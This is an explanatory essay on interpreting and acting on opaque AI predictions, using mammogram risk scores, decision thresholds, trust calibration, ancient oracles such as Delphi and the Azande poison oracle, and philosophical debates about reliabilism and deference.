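# Interpreting and Acting on Predictions from Opaque AI Systems

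## Opaque predictions and the decisions made from them

An opaque AI system is one whose users cannot follow the steps from its input to its output well enough to check them. Such a system may estimate whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant will commit another offence. Both estimates are predictions in the broad sense of claims about something the user does not yet know, whether a future event or a present fact. Someone then has to work out what the prediction means and what to do about it, without the reasons a human adviser could normally give.

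Transpara is a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer risk, with 10 as the highest score, but gives no reasons for its scores. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of it on 117,709 screening examinations that two Norwegian centres had carried out between 2009 and 2018. The paper prints the images of a 53-year-old woman whose screening found an invasive tumour four millimetres across. Version 2.1 gave her images a 10 and marked the suspicious spot, while version 1.7 gave the same images a 5, which counts as low risk. Her radiologists saw neither score, because the study ran both versions afterwards.

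A score of 10 means that an examination ranks among roughly the most suspicious tenth. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the software gives each examination a raw score and then sorts the raw scores into ten steps, with roughly a tenth of all examinations in each. A 10 therefore does not mean a probability of 10% or ten times the danger of a 1.

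Most women in that tenth do not have breast cancer. Version 2.1 gave a 10 to 12,605 of the Norwegian examinations, and radiologists found cancer in 689 of those, or 5.5%. Another 89 women in the group had an interval cancer, which doctors diagnosed in the two years after the screening had found nothing. Counting them brings the share to about 6.2%. A score of 10 still raises the chance that screening will find cancer nearly ninefold, because screening found cancer in only about 0.6% of all the examinations. Only 77 of the 80,483 examinations that scored between 1 and 7 belonged to women with either kind of cancer, or about one in a thousand.

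Other systems do output a probability. On 30 May 2025, the US medical device regulator authorised one called Allix5, from the company Clairity (FDA, 2025). It reads a screening mammogram and returns the percentage chance that the woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. A Boston hospital has since given a patient its first Allix5 score, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*.

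### From the prediction to the decision

The FDA separated Allix5's percentage from the clinical decisions doctors might make with it. Under the authorisation, the software does not diagnose cancer or recommend care, and no one should base a clinical decision on its output alone. The radiologist is to look at the percentage only after reading the mammogram, which also gives some protection against automation bias, the tendency of a machine's suggestion to sway human judgement.

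The separation matters for more than legal reasons, because a probability of 5.5% does not settle whether to call a woman back for more tests. Suppose the only options are recall and no recall. Let p be the probability of cancer, B the benefit of finding a cancer now instead of later, and C the harm of recalling a healthy woman: the worry, the extra imaging and possibly a needle biopsy. Recall is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C). Two hypothetical clinics could accept the same prediction but decide differently because they weigh B against C differently. If one clinic considers an early find worth 30 needless recalls, its threshold is 1/31, about 3.2%, and it recalls the woman. If the other considers an early find worth ten, its threshold is 1/11, about 9.1%, and it does not recall her.

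In the Norwegian data, radiologists made 3,808 recalls, of which 737, or roughly one in five, led to a cancer diagnosis. Recalling everyone whom version 2.1 scored 10 would have more than tripled recalls and still missed 48 of those 737 cancers, but doctors would also have examined the 89 women with interval cancers earlier. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on B and C, which the software does not contain.

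Real decisions have more than two options (an ultrasound, a biopsy, another mammogram in six months), each with its own drawbacks. They also depend on facts the software may never have received, such as a lump the patient has felt.

A screening programme can use the score for triage, sending low-scoring examinations to one radiologist and the others to two. Nobody then decides case by case how many radiologists will read an examination, because a cut-off set in advance determines it. A software update can change which examinations fall below that cut-off. Between versions 1.7 and 2.1, the scores of 58 of the 737 cancers found by screening rose to 10, and the scores of 11 fell from 10 to a lower value. The newer version is better on balance, but a hospital that adopts it and keeps the old cut-off has changed its triage policy, possibly without intending to.

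Opaque scores can still be useful, and the MASAI trial showed benefits without anyone having to explain individual scores. In this randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, which used Transpara, readings with the software's help found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

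### Where opacity comes from

In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale of the models. All three keep the radiologist from understanding how the system arrived at its score of 10.

Secrecy is the simplest reason an AI system can be opaque. The maker of Transpara, which reads mammograms, treats the details of its training data as proprietary. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the company has disclosed only general information: version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-confirmed cancers. Another reason is users' lack of technical training. Most radiologists could not read the code even if the company published everything.

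For a reader with full access and the right education, the remaining obstacle is scale. A neural network, the kind of model used here, turns the pixels of an image into a score through many layers of arithmetic, using an enormous quantity of numbers called weights. Engineers did not choose these weights; an automatic procedure adjusted them little by little until the outputs fitted the training examples. As a result, an engineer usually can't point to a single weight for "irregular edge" or "dense tissue".

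Publishing a network's weights makes the model public, but it doesn't explain the model's predictions, and the training data can stay secret. A radiologist who downloads the file lacks the training to use it. An engineer can repeat every multiplication and get the same output without learning what in the image produced it. Publication does make experiments on the model possible, which is a real gain, but an experiment doesn't directly reveal how the model reached a prediction. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) studied Mirai, a network that predicts breast cancer better than the standard clinical risk models. The researchers had the network to work with, yet "no one knew how it made its decisions", as Jon Donnelly put it in *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America.

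*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Under the weaker definition, opacity depends on the person and can end, for example when a court order lifts secrecy or the person gets the necessary training. Opacity caused by a system's scale looks much more like the essential kind. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice, and large neural networks fit that description well.

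His definition is strict, because few people know *all* the relevant elements of anything they depend on. A March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber instead treats opacity as a practical trade-off between the value of an output and the effort needed to inspect the steps behind it in the time available. It adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense. The Norwegian programme supports this point. Two radiologists there score every mammogram independently, and they sometimes disagree. Among the 58 cancers whose score rose to 10 in the newer software, 23 had looked normal to one radiologist and suspicious to the other. When the radiologists disagree, they meet to discuss the images and decide together. The software can contribute a number and a mark to that meeting, but it cannot answer questions about them.

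Humphreys also pointed to an older puzzle about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that its display is accurate. Radiologists trust an X-ray detector without working through its physics. If a long record of accuracy is enough for the detector, it is not obvious why a neural network should need more.

### Readable models, added explanations and stated reasons

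People who want more than a record usually ask for an explanation of why the system produced a particular output. "Explanation" can mean very different things.

Some models are simple enough to read, such as a short table of points for age, family history and so on, which a doctor can add up herself. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should build readable models from the outset when the stakes are high, because attempts to explain black boxes tend to perpetuate bad practice. A common worry is that readable models predict less well. Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, tested this on breast cancer risk. They built AsymMirai, which bases its prediction on local differences between the left and right breasts, and it came close to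 the predictive power of the opaque model Mirai. A radiologist can look at where the breasts differ and judge the difference for herself. AsymMirai is still a deep learning model, so it is only partly readable, and one success with mammograms does not show that a readable model can predict comparably well on every task.

Another approach is to add an explanation to a finished black box. A second procedure probes the model, for example by finding the pixels that would change the score most if altered, and displays the result as a coloured map. Such an explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, but it can look plausible without being faithful. Donnelly and colleagues also concluded that left-right difference was key to Mirai's own reasoning. A close match in predictive power is not enough to establish that this explanation is faithful, because two models can reach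 similar answers in different ways.

Transpara's marks fall somewhere in between. The software scores each suspicious region, and in version 1.7 a region that scores 60 or more out of 100 gives the whole examination a 10. The mark therefore faithfully shows which region set off the score, but the radiologist still has to guess what was wrong there.

Users can ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, for reasons and get them in fluent prose. But a language model generates its reasons the same way as its answer, by producing likely text one piece at a time. This process doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe the computation that led to the answer. If a model calls a growth on a scan "malignant" and cites its irregular edge, the edge may have led to that answer, or the model may be producing the sort of thing radiologists write in such reports.

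### Trust and reliance

A user who cannot check the steps has to fall back on trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition researchers still use, describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, whether or not the user trusts it. A radiologist may distrust the software but follow it because she is behind schedule, while a colleague may trust it but leave it switched off because it slows him down.

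*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Agreement alone does not reveal either, because a person who agrees with the system may already have held the same opinion.

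The distinction is older than modern AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, and its disuse, which is neglecting it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because whoever set the alarm did not account for how rare the condition is. Screening is open to this problem because about 17 in 18 examinations with a score of 10 lead to no cancer diagnosis at that screening. A radiologist who has searched a dozen of them and found nothing may search the next ones less carefully.

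The definitions don't fully fit risk scores because they assume that advice is either right or wrong. If a woman who scores a 10 turns out to be healthy, the score was not necessarily wrong. For scores, over-reliance has to mean something like giving the number more weight than its record supports, such as treating a 10 as a diagnosis or treating a low five-year risk as a reason to skip the next screening, which is a danger the FDA lists for Allix5.

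Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. (For probabilities, calibration means something different. About 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should turn out true.) Lee and See added that good trust is also specific, meaning that it differs from one function of the system to another and changes when circumstances change the system's capability. For example, version 2.1 of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. A radiologist with calibrated trust would expect the software's scores to match her own judgement about tumours she can see, and would rely on them much less for those she is likely to miss. She would also revise her expectations after an update.

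### What the user has to find out

Before she acts on the score of 10, the radiologist needs to know what it measures. Transpara ranks images by how suspicious they look now, whereas Allix5 estimates the five-year cancer risk of a woman with no known cancer. Someone who confuses the two will either alarm a patient or falsely reassure her.

She needs to know how reliable the output is on cases like this one. All the Norwegian images came from one model of Siemens machine. Allix5 accepts images from only two Hologic systems, and FDA requires the label for such software to name the patient groups in which it has not been validated. Good average performance doesn't show that the software is reliable for those groups.

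She may also have information that the software lacks. Larsen and colleagues excluded women whom the programme had recalled because of self-reported symptoms, so the 5.5% figure does not describe a patient who says she has found a lump. For such a patient, even a score of 1 would be a poor reason to stop looking.

The FDA requires Clairity to monitor how Allix5 performs once it is on sale and to report its findings to users. The clinical decision stays with the professional who reads the percentage Allix5 produces. The FDA's authorisation does not settle who is at fault if the professional follows that percentage and a patient is harmed.

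## The comparison with oracles

People acted on unexplained answers long before there were computers. In the ancient Greek world, kings and cities sent questions to oracles, shrines where a priest or priestess gave what believers took to be a god's reply, usually without reasons. Writers on AI often compare opaque systems with these oracles, sometimes as an insult. The comparison is more useful than that because people who consulted oracles, like users of opaque AI, had to decide whether to believe an answer and what it meant, and some of them did so carefully.

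### Croesus and the great empire

The best-known story comes from Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC (*Histories* 1.46–56 and 1.91). Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, feared the growing power of Persia under Cyrus and wondered whether to attack. To learn which oracle he could believe, he first sent messengers to seven of them, with orders to ask what the king was doing on the hundredth day after they left his capital, Sardis. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot with a bronze lid, because he thought nobody could guess it. The priestess at Delphi replied that she smelled tortoise cooking in bronze with lamb's flesh. Croesus concluded that Delphi was genuine. He thought the same of the oracle of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could not find out what it had answered.

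Croesus sent both shrines rich gifts and asked whether he should march against the Persians. Both replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Delighted, he asked Delphi whether his reign would be long, and the priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, whom Cyrus now ruled. Croesus assumed that no mule would ever be king. He attacked, fought one indecisive battle and went home. Cyrus followed him and took Sardis.

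After his capture, Croesus sent messengers to Delphi to ask whether the god was ashamed. The priestess replied that the god had delayed the fall of Sardis by three years, a claim nobody could check, and that Croesus should have asked which empire the god meant. She explained that the mule in an earlier prophecy was Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father. Croesus accepted that the fault was his own.

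Herodotus wrote about a century after the fall of Sardis, so the story is poor evidence of what happened at Delphi, but it is still a good account of how a careful person makes a mistake.

Croesus's test was better than it may look, because he knew the right answer, the oracles had no ordinary way of knowing it, and a lucky guess was very unlikely. (If he had asked seven guessers a yes-or-no question, the probability that at least one would get it right would have been 127 in 128, and he would have learned almost nothing by picking a winner.) His mistake was to test the oracles on something happening far away in the present and then ask them about a war that had not begun. Success on the first kind of question is weak evidence of success on the second. Similarly, in the case of the Norwegian mammograms, a hospital that tested Transpara only on cancers that radiologists had found at screening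 would greatly overestimate its performance on interval cancers.

Croesus also interpreted an ambiguous answer in his own favour. If a war between two empires ends with one of them destroyed, "a great empire will fall" is true whoever wins. Evidence favours one outcome over another only if it is more probable under that outcome, and this answer was equally probable under victory and defeat. Even someone certain that it was true could have used it to rule out a draw, but had no reason to change his odds of victory against defeat.

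### The wooden wall

The Athenians handled a Delphic answer differently (7.140–143). When the Persian king Xerxes marched on Greece in 480 BC, the priestess at Delphi told their envoys to flee to the ends of the earth. The envoys went back as suppliants and asked for a better answer. This time the priestess promised that only a wooden wall would hold, advised retreat before the army, and ended by saying that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy women's sons. The envoys wrote this down and put it before the people at home.

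Some of the older men said the wall was the thorn hedge that had once fenced the Acropolis, the city's citadel. Others said it meant ships. The professional interpreters of oracles took the line about Salamis to foretell an Athenian defeat at sea and advised everyone to leave and settle elsewhere. Themistocles, a rising politician, objected that a god who foresaw such a defeat would have called the island cruel, so the dead must be the enemy's. The Athenians preferred his reading, fought at Salamis and won. The Persians meanwhile took the Acropolis from the few who had stayed there behind a barricade of planks.

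Public argument brought out the rival readings of Delphi's answer before the Athenians acted, obliged somebody to defend each one, and let the citizens overrule the experts. Croesus had nobody to tell him that the empire in his prophecy might be his own. The argument did not make the answer given to Athens any more accurate, and the tone of an adjective in it was poor evidence of who would win a sea battle. But the case for the ships also rested on a fact the Athenians knew without Delphi, that they had recently built a large fleet.

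### The poison oracle and its second test

Some oracles had a built-in check. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande, a people of central Africa, put questions to a poison. An operator gave a dose to a young fowl and asked the poison to kill it if, say, a certain man's witchcraft was making a relative ill, and to spare it if not. For important matters, the operator then gave poison to a second fowl and reversed the question, so that a death in the first test needed a survival in the second to confirm it. If both fowls died or both lived, there was no valid verdict.

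Suppose the poison's effect is unrelated to the truth, and it kills each fowl with probability q, independently of the other. The first fowl dies and the second lives with probability q(1 − q), and the reverse happens with the same probability. If the poison kills nine fowls in ten, 82% of the pairs give contradictory answers and the operator discards them, while the remaining 18% divide equally between yes and no. The second test therefore removes any bias due to the strength of the poison, but the remaining answers to yes-or-no questions are still right only half the time, as they would be with a fair coin.

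A consistency check can show that something has gone wrong, but it can't measure accuracy, because answers that agree can all be wrong. To measure accuracy, someone has to learn the truth another way, as a biopsy does for a mammogram, and compare. The Azande mostly asked the poison oracle about witchcraft, which they had no other way to check. When the oracle contradicted itself, they could say that someone had gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, or that a witch had interfered. A procedure that everybody accepts can settle a question even if its answer is wrong. Evans-Pritchard, who did not believe in witchcraft, kept a supply of the poison for his own household's affairs and found it as satisfactory a way of running them as any other he knew.

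Repetition is an even weaker check on many AI systems. A network with fixed weights that reads the same image twice will normally return the same score, so the second reading adds no information. A user can sometimes catch a chatbot in a contradiction by reversing a question. But if the model has learned a falsehood from its training text, it may affirm it and deny the opposite every time, passing a test that the fowls would often have failed.

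### Results without causes

Browne and Swift's *The Other Side* (2018) treats the comparison between AI and oracles partly as performance art. It presents an apparatus for carrying out a neural network's algorithm by hand, as a ritual, to make a familiar technique look strange. This exercise can lead people to question their assumptions about neural networks, but it cannot show whether a given network's outputs are any good.

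The sociologist Elena Esposito argues in *Artificial Communication* (2022) that algorithmic forecasts have returned to the kind of answer a diviner gave, which addressed one person about one matter and did not show the working. Traditional statistics, by contrast, describes averages in a population. The likeness holds for the form of the answer, but checking the software's accuracy still takes a group, because one healthy woman with a score of 10 is almost no evidence either way.

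*Algorithmic Divination* (Lazaro, 2023) revisits an ancient argument about whether a record of accurate predictions is enough reason to trust a method nobody can explain. In 44 BC the Roman statesman Cicero, who was an augur (a priest who read the flight of birds), wrote a dialogue on divination between himself and his brother Quintus. Quintus defends the practice and asks people to "examine the results rather than the causes". He says nobody knows why frogs give warning of rain either, yet they are hardly ever wrong. Lazaro compares this with the claim in a modern handbook of predictive analytics that "prediction trumps explanation".

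Cicero, speaking as Marcus, his first name, replies with two objections that are easily confused. The first is that there is no intelligible link between the sign and the event, such as between a cleft in an animal's liver and somebody finding a treasure. The second is that the supposed record of observations does not exist. "How long, pray, did the observations last?" he asks, and how did the soothsayers agree which part of the liver was unfavourable? Quintus had offered a list of successes, which might be luck or invention. Lazaro cites recent research on divination to add that people overrate it partly because they underreport its failures.

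The first objection applies to an opaque network, since nobody can fully explain how the pixels lead to the score. The second can be answered in the Norwegian case, because the researchers had a long run of screenings with known outcomes and counted the software's failures as well as its successes. Quintus was right that a record of results can justify relying on a sign without a known cause, but he had no such record. Marcus himself accepted the forecasts of doctors and ships' pilots, although he thought they rested on natural causes as well as experience.

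Lazaro also argues that the Roman rules for reading signs were so complex that hardly anyone could challenge the system, and that people blamed the interpreter when a forecast failed. Delphi similarly told Croesus that he had misread its prophecy.

### Interpreters on a cargo ship

Larsson and Viktorelius (2022), in *Reducing the contingency of the world*, found some of these habits in a present-day engineering project. They observed the development of a machine-learning system that used past data on ships and weather to predict how a cargo ship would behave, so that its crew could burn less fuel and still arrive on time. One developer described the product to potential customers as "automagic" and a "crystal ball". A data science manager disliked such talk because it led customers to overestimate the system.

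The data specialists acted like diviners interpreting for clients. They knew little about sailing and the crews knew little about the model, so someone had to translate between them. Interviews showed that the system's estimates often contradicted what crews knew from experience of the ship and the weather. When a prediction disappointed its users, people on the project sometimes blamed the model's design and sometimes said the user had used the tool incorrectly. They also worried about spoofing, in which an outsider passes off false data as coming from a trusted source. Larsson and Viktorelius compare spoofing to counter-magic, the hostile spells that practitioners blame when a ritual fails.

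Some of these excuses are better than others. If the training data contained no storms of a certain kind, the model may well fail in such a storm, and the engineers can say so before the ship sails. The software can also warn the crew when readings leave the expected range. This kind of excuse limits the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and the engineers can check that limit against a log of voyages. But if people say "You used it wrongly" only after a failure, they can excuse any system, however bad its record.

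Larsson and Viktorelius accept that engineers can evaluate machine-learning predictions systematically and explain many of the errors, which nobody can do for magic, although some wrong predictions will go unnoticed. Their study is good evidence of how people interpret and excuse a prediction, but it gives no error rates or measured fuel savings, and it doesn't establish whether the crews or the system were right when they disagreed.

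### Oracles in science

When scientists call an algorithm an "oracle", they assume that it is accurate. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines oracles as black-box algorithms that accurately predict empirical data. Its main example is AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The paper describes the system's accuracy as superhuman, but adds that the system cannot directly contribute a theory of how proteins fold.

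AlphaFold 2 earned its reputation in a test much like the one Croesus devised, but larger. In 2020 it entered CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers have the answers, score predictions for many proteins, and ask the kind of question biologists later want answered. A biologist can still repeat Croesus's first mistake by treating AlphaFold 2's record on finished structures as evidence of how well it does a different task. Kaiser and colleagues quote the chemist Alan Fersht, who warned that working out a protein's folding pathway is a different type of challenge from predicting its structure.

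Kaiser and colleagues use the term "oracular crisis" because AI systems now make accurate predictions without giving scientists a theory they can understand. They describe three responses. Some scientists accept the oracle and use it to find facts, much as they would use a microscope. Others try to understand how it works, either by designing a more readable model or by probing a finished one. Kaiser and colleagues favour the third response, in which the machine stays opaque but produces a mathematical theory instead of just a prediction. Scientists could then test the theory without knowing how the machine reached it, just as they can test a physicist's theory without examining the physicist's brain.

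### Records, repeats and altered inputs

The oracle at Delphi and an AI system can both have authority without giving reasons, and both can give answers that need an interpreter. A radiologist who reads a Transpara score of 10 as a 10% probability misinterprets an ambiguous answer, much as Croesus did. But the oracle and the AI system differ in what an investigator can do with them.

An investigator can measure a model's error rate if the truth eventually comes out and somebody records it, and can also check the model's calibration if it gives probabilities. Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy*, a review of a 2026 book on prediction, notes that Greek soothsayers had no concept of probability, so nobody could have checked their calibration. An investigator can also ask old questions again, as Larsen and colleagues did with two versions of Transpara, but no Athenian could ask last year's priestess about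 this year's war. An investigator can change the input too, for instance by covering the marked region of a mammogram to see whether the score falls, but Croesus could not find out whether the oracle would have answered differently if his army had been half the size.

All this depends on access to the system and to the outcomes it predicts. A company may forbid such experiments or replace the model without notice, and some predictions concern events that nobody observes. Even when a good record exists, a doctor who has never seen it can rely only on the system's reputation, much as a visitor to Delphi relied on the oracle's.

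### Véliz on prediction as power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that accuracy is often the wrong thing to look at. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) describes AI as the new Oracle of Delphi and technology executives as its prophets. She outlined the argument to Tyler McBrien of the website Lawfare in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026). She says that a prediction sounds like a description but is at best an educated guess, because facts belong to the past and present. Often a prediction works as a command. Someone who says that it will rain, for example, is telling you to take an umbrella. An executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything is selling AI, and if people believe the prediction, they help to bring it about.

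In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, her own summary of the book, Véliz tells a story about the French king Louis XI. Alarmed that his astrologer had correctly predicted a lady's death, the king decided to have him thrown from a window. First he asked the astrologer how long he would live. "I will die three days before Your Majesty", the man replied, and the king spared him. The prediction protected the astrologer whether or not he could read the stars, because the king could test it only by risking his own life.

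In her view, institutions use numbers in a similar way. She told McBrien that bureaucrats promoted statistics because they had neither divine right nor votes to justify their decisions, and that opaque algorithms now help shield decision-makers from blame. She objects most strongly to predictions about individuals. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation at Oxford, she accepts forecasts about populations, for public health or supply chains, but argues against using a prediction to refuse someone a job or a grant. She objects even more to using one in the justice system. She argues that a person turned down because of a prediction cannot refute it, and that the refusal may make it come true.

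In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book in The Philosopher, Martin Cohen rejects Véliz's premise that statements about the future are not yet facts. He answers that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that, barring some upheaval in the solar system, the sun will rise in the east, so at least some statements about the future look factual. But this dispute matters less than it seems to. Even if "it will rain tomorrow" is not yet a fact, a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time has a measured record of reliability that an astrologer lacks. Such a record is the main reply to Véliz's comparison with oracles.

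Véliz partly agrees. She told McBrien that she looks at her weather app every day, and she praised the use of AI to pick out promising molecules for laboratories to test. She explains that predictions affect the people they are about, but do not affect things. The mammogram score does not fit this distinction neatly. It is about a particular woman, but a score of 10 cannot give her a tumour, and whether she has one now is already a fact. The danger Véliz describes seems to depend more on whether the prediction can change the outcome than on whether it is about a person.

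Her claim that such predictions are "not falsifiable" is also too broad. A defendant in jail cannot prove that he would have committed no offence if released. But if a court's software gives each of a thousand released defendants a 70% risk of reoffending and only 400 of them reoffend, the predictions were wrong for the group. This helps an individual defendant only if someone collects the figures and he can use them to contest the decision.

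A record of accuracy also does not settle Véliz's question about power, which is who may make predictions about whom. During the pandemic, when British students could not sit their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. The students protested in the streets and the government gave way. Véliz told McBrien that this was possible because the harm was collective and public, while most people whom an algorithm treats unjustly either never learn of it or face it alone. In the Oxford conversation, she told Caroline Green that ancient Rome made it illegal to predict a person's death because the subjects of such predictions were often murdered.

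## Arguments about deferring to a system that gives no reasons

To defer to a source is to accept its conclusion because of its standing, without knowing the reasons for it. People do this every day with doctors and thermometers, but on different grounds. A doctor who calls a mole harmless is giving testimony. She believes what she says, can usually explain it and may be held accountable for it. A thermometer's reading expresses no belief, and people accept it because the thermometer's makers know how it works and have checked it against other thermometers.

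An opaque AI system resembles both an instrument and an expert. It answers the kind of question people used to take to an expert, but it has no reputation to lose, and unlike a thermometer it is opaque even to its makers. Duede (2022) argues that deep learning models fit neither category, so the usual grounds for relying on instruments or experts do not apply to them. He also denies that a model's past success is enough by itself to justify relying on it. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether past success is enough.

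### What a score means

People have to know what an output claims before they can say whether it is true. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Lucie, whose bank turns her down because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. It also shows her the roughly 100,000 numbers that describe her and lets her watch the calculation run. None of this answers her question, because the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation if it had been trained on other data.

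Cappelen and Dever answer with a form of externalism, the view that what a word or state means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head or, here, outside the machine. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's well-known version, a name refers to someone because a chain of use leads back to the occasion when she was given it, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about her. Cappelen and Dever similarly argue that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of the system's causal history. If they are right, Lucie could never learn what 550 means just by examining the network's internals.

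That history also affects what would count as a good record. SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. The training rewarded the network for agreeing with the assessors, so it could pick up their prejudices as well as their skill. A record of agreeing with assessors would therefore not show how well SmartCredit predicts who repays. Transpara has less of this problem because biopsies had confirmed the cancers in its training mammograms.

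### The reliabilist case

The argument that a track record can justify belief comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's cup is likely to be good too.

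Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations, which Humphreys had called opaque. Their theory, computational reliabilism, is stricter than Goldman's because it requires researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. These reasons can come from four sources: verifying that the program solves its equations correctly and validating its results against measurements; checking whether quite different models give the same result; looking at how well the same techniques worked in earlier projects; and drawing on expert knowledge, which is rather weak on its own.

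Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy predicted nearly the same peak time but differed by 5% to 10% on the share of people infected. Their agreement is some reason to believe the timing, although models can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Any method of checking a model, including this kind of comparison, must itself be reliable. Durán and Formanek accept that this starts a chain of justification and admit that they cannot say where it ends.

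*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and uses a notorious case to argue that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else. Given one random face from each group, the network scored the convicted or wanted person higher with probability 0.954, where guessing would give 0.5. (Durán misreads this figure as the share of faces classified correctly.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing known about these connects crime with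 the distance between someone's eyes.

He therefore wants evidence that the system rests on relevant science and has survived scrutiny by people able to reject it, as well as evidence of technical performance. One could object that a stricter test would have been enough, but someone has to suspect a flaw before designing a test for it, and that suspicion usually comes from background knowledge. In this case, the photographs of convicts came from police sources and the others from the web, so the network may have learned only to tell the two kinds of photograph apart. Testing it on photographs that all came from one source could have exposed this.

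A system's track record can also differ from place to place. Durán says that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Those doctors could have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that the system erred, but it does show that a hospital can't simply rely on the system's record in another country.

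In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) doubts that evidence from outside a system is enough to show that it is reliable. He argues that an artefact's reliability necessarily depends on features inside it, and that opacity about errors is a separate problem. If nobody can tell why a network failed on one mammogram, it is hard to predict which others it will fail on.

A record also describes many past cases, but the user has to decide about one present case. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) discusses this problem for people and software that work together. If a doctor using a system has done better than either alone, a result called synergy or complementarity, that is evidence that the joint process is reliable. But researchers can calculate complementarity only after they learn the true answers,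 so the doctor cannot use it to decide whether to believe herself or the system about today's patient. A doctor and a system that are both inaccurate can also do better together than alone and still be inaccurate.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The reliabilist case perhaps looks strongest in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often fail to meet the standard that critics want to impose on opaque AI. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century though nobody is sure why it works. London borrows Aristotle's point that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory. He adds that a clinician's reasoning about how a drug will suit an unusual patient is often as hard for others to inspect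 as that of an opaque AI system.

Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because a theory of cancer implied that taking out more tissue would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

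London even defends a system that is often cited as a warning. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Caruana's team preferred a readable model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the models correctly predicted who dies under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use those predictions to decide who needs treatment. He would restrict each system to tasks on which researchers have tested it. That seems right, but the pattern first came to light through a set of readable rules learned from the same records. This is a reason to build a readable model even if the hospital then uses another.

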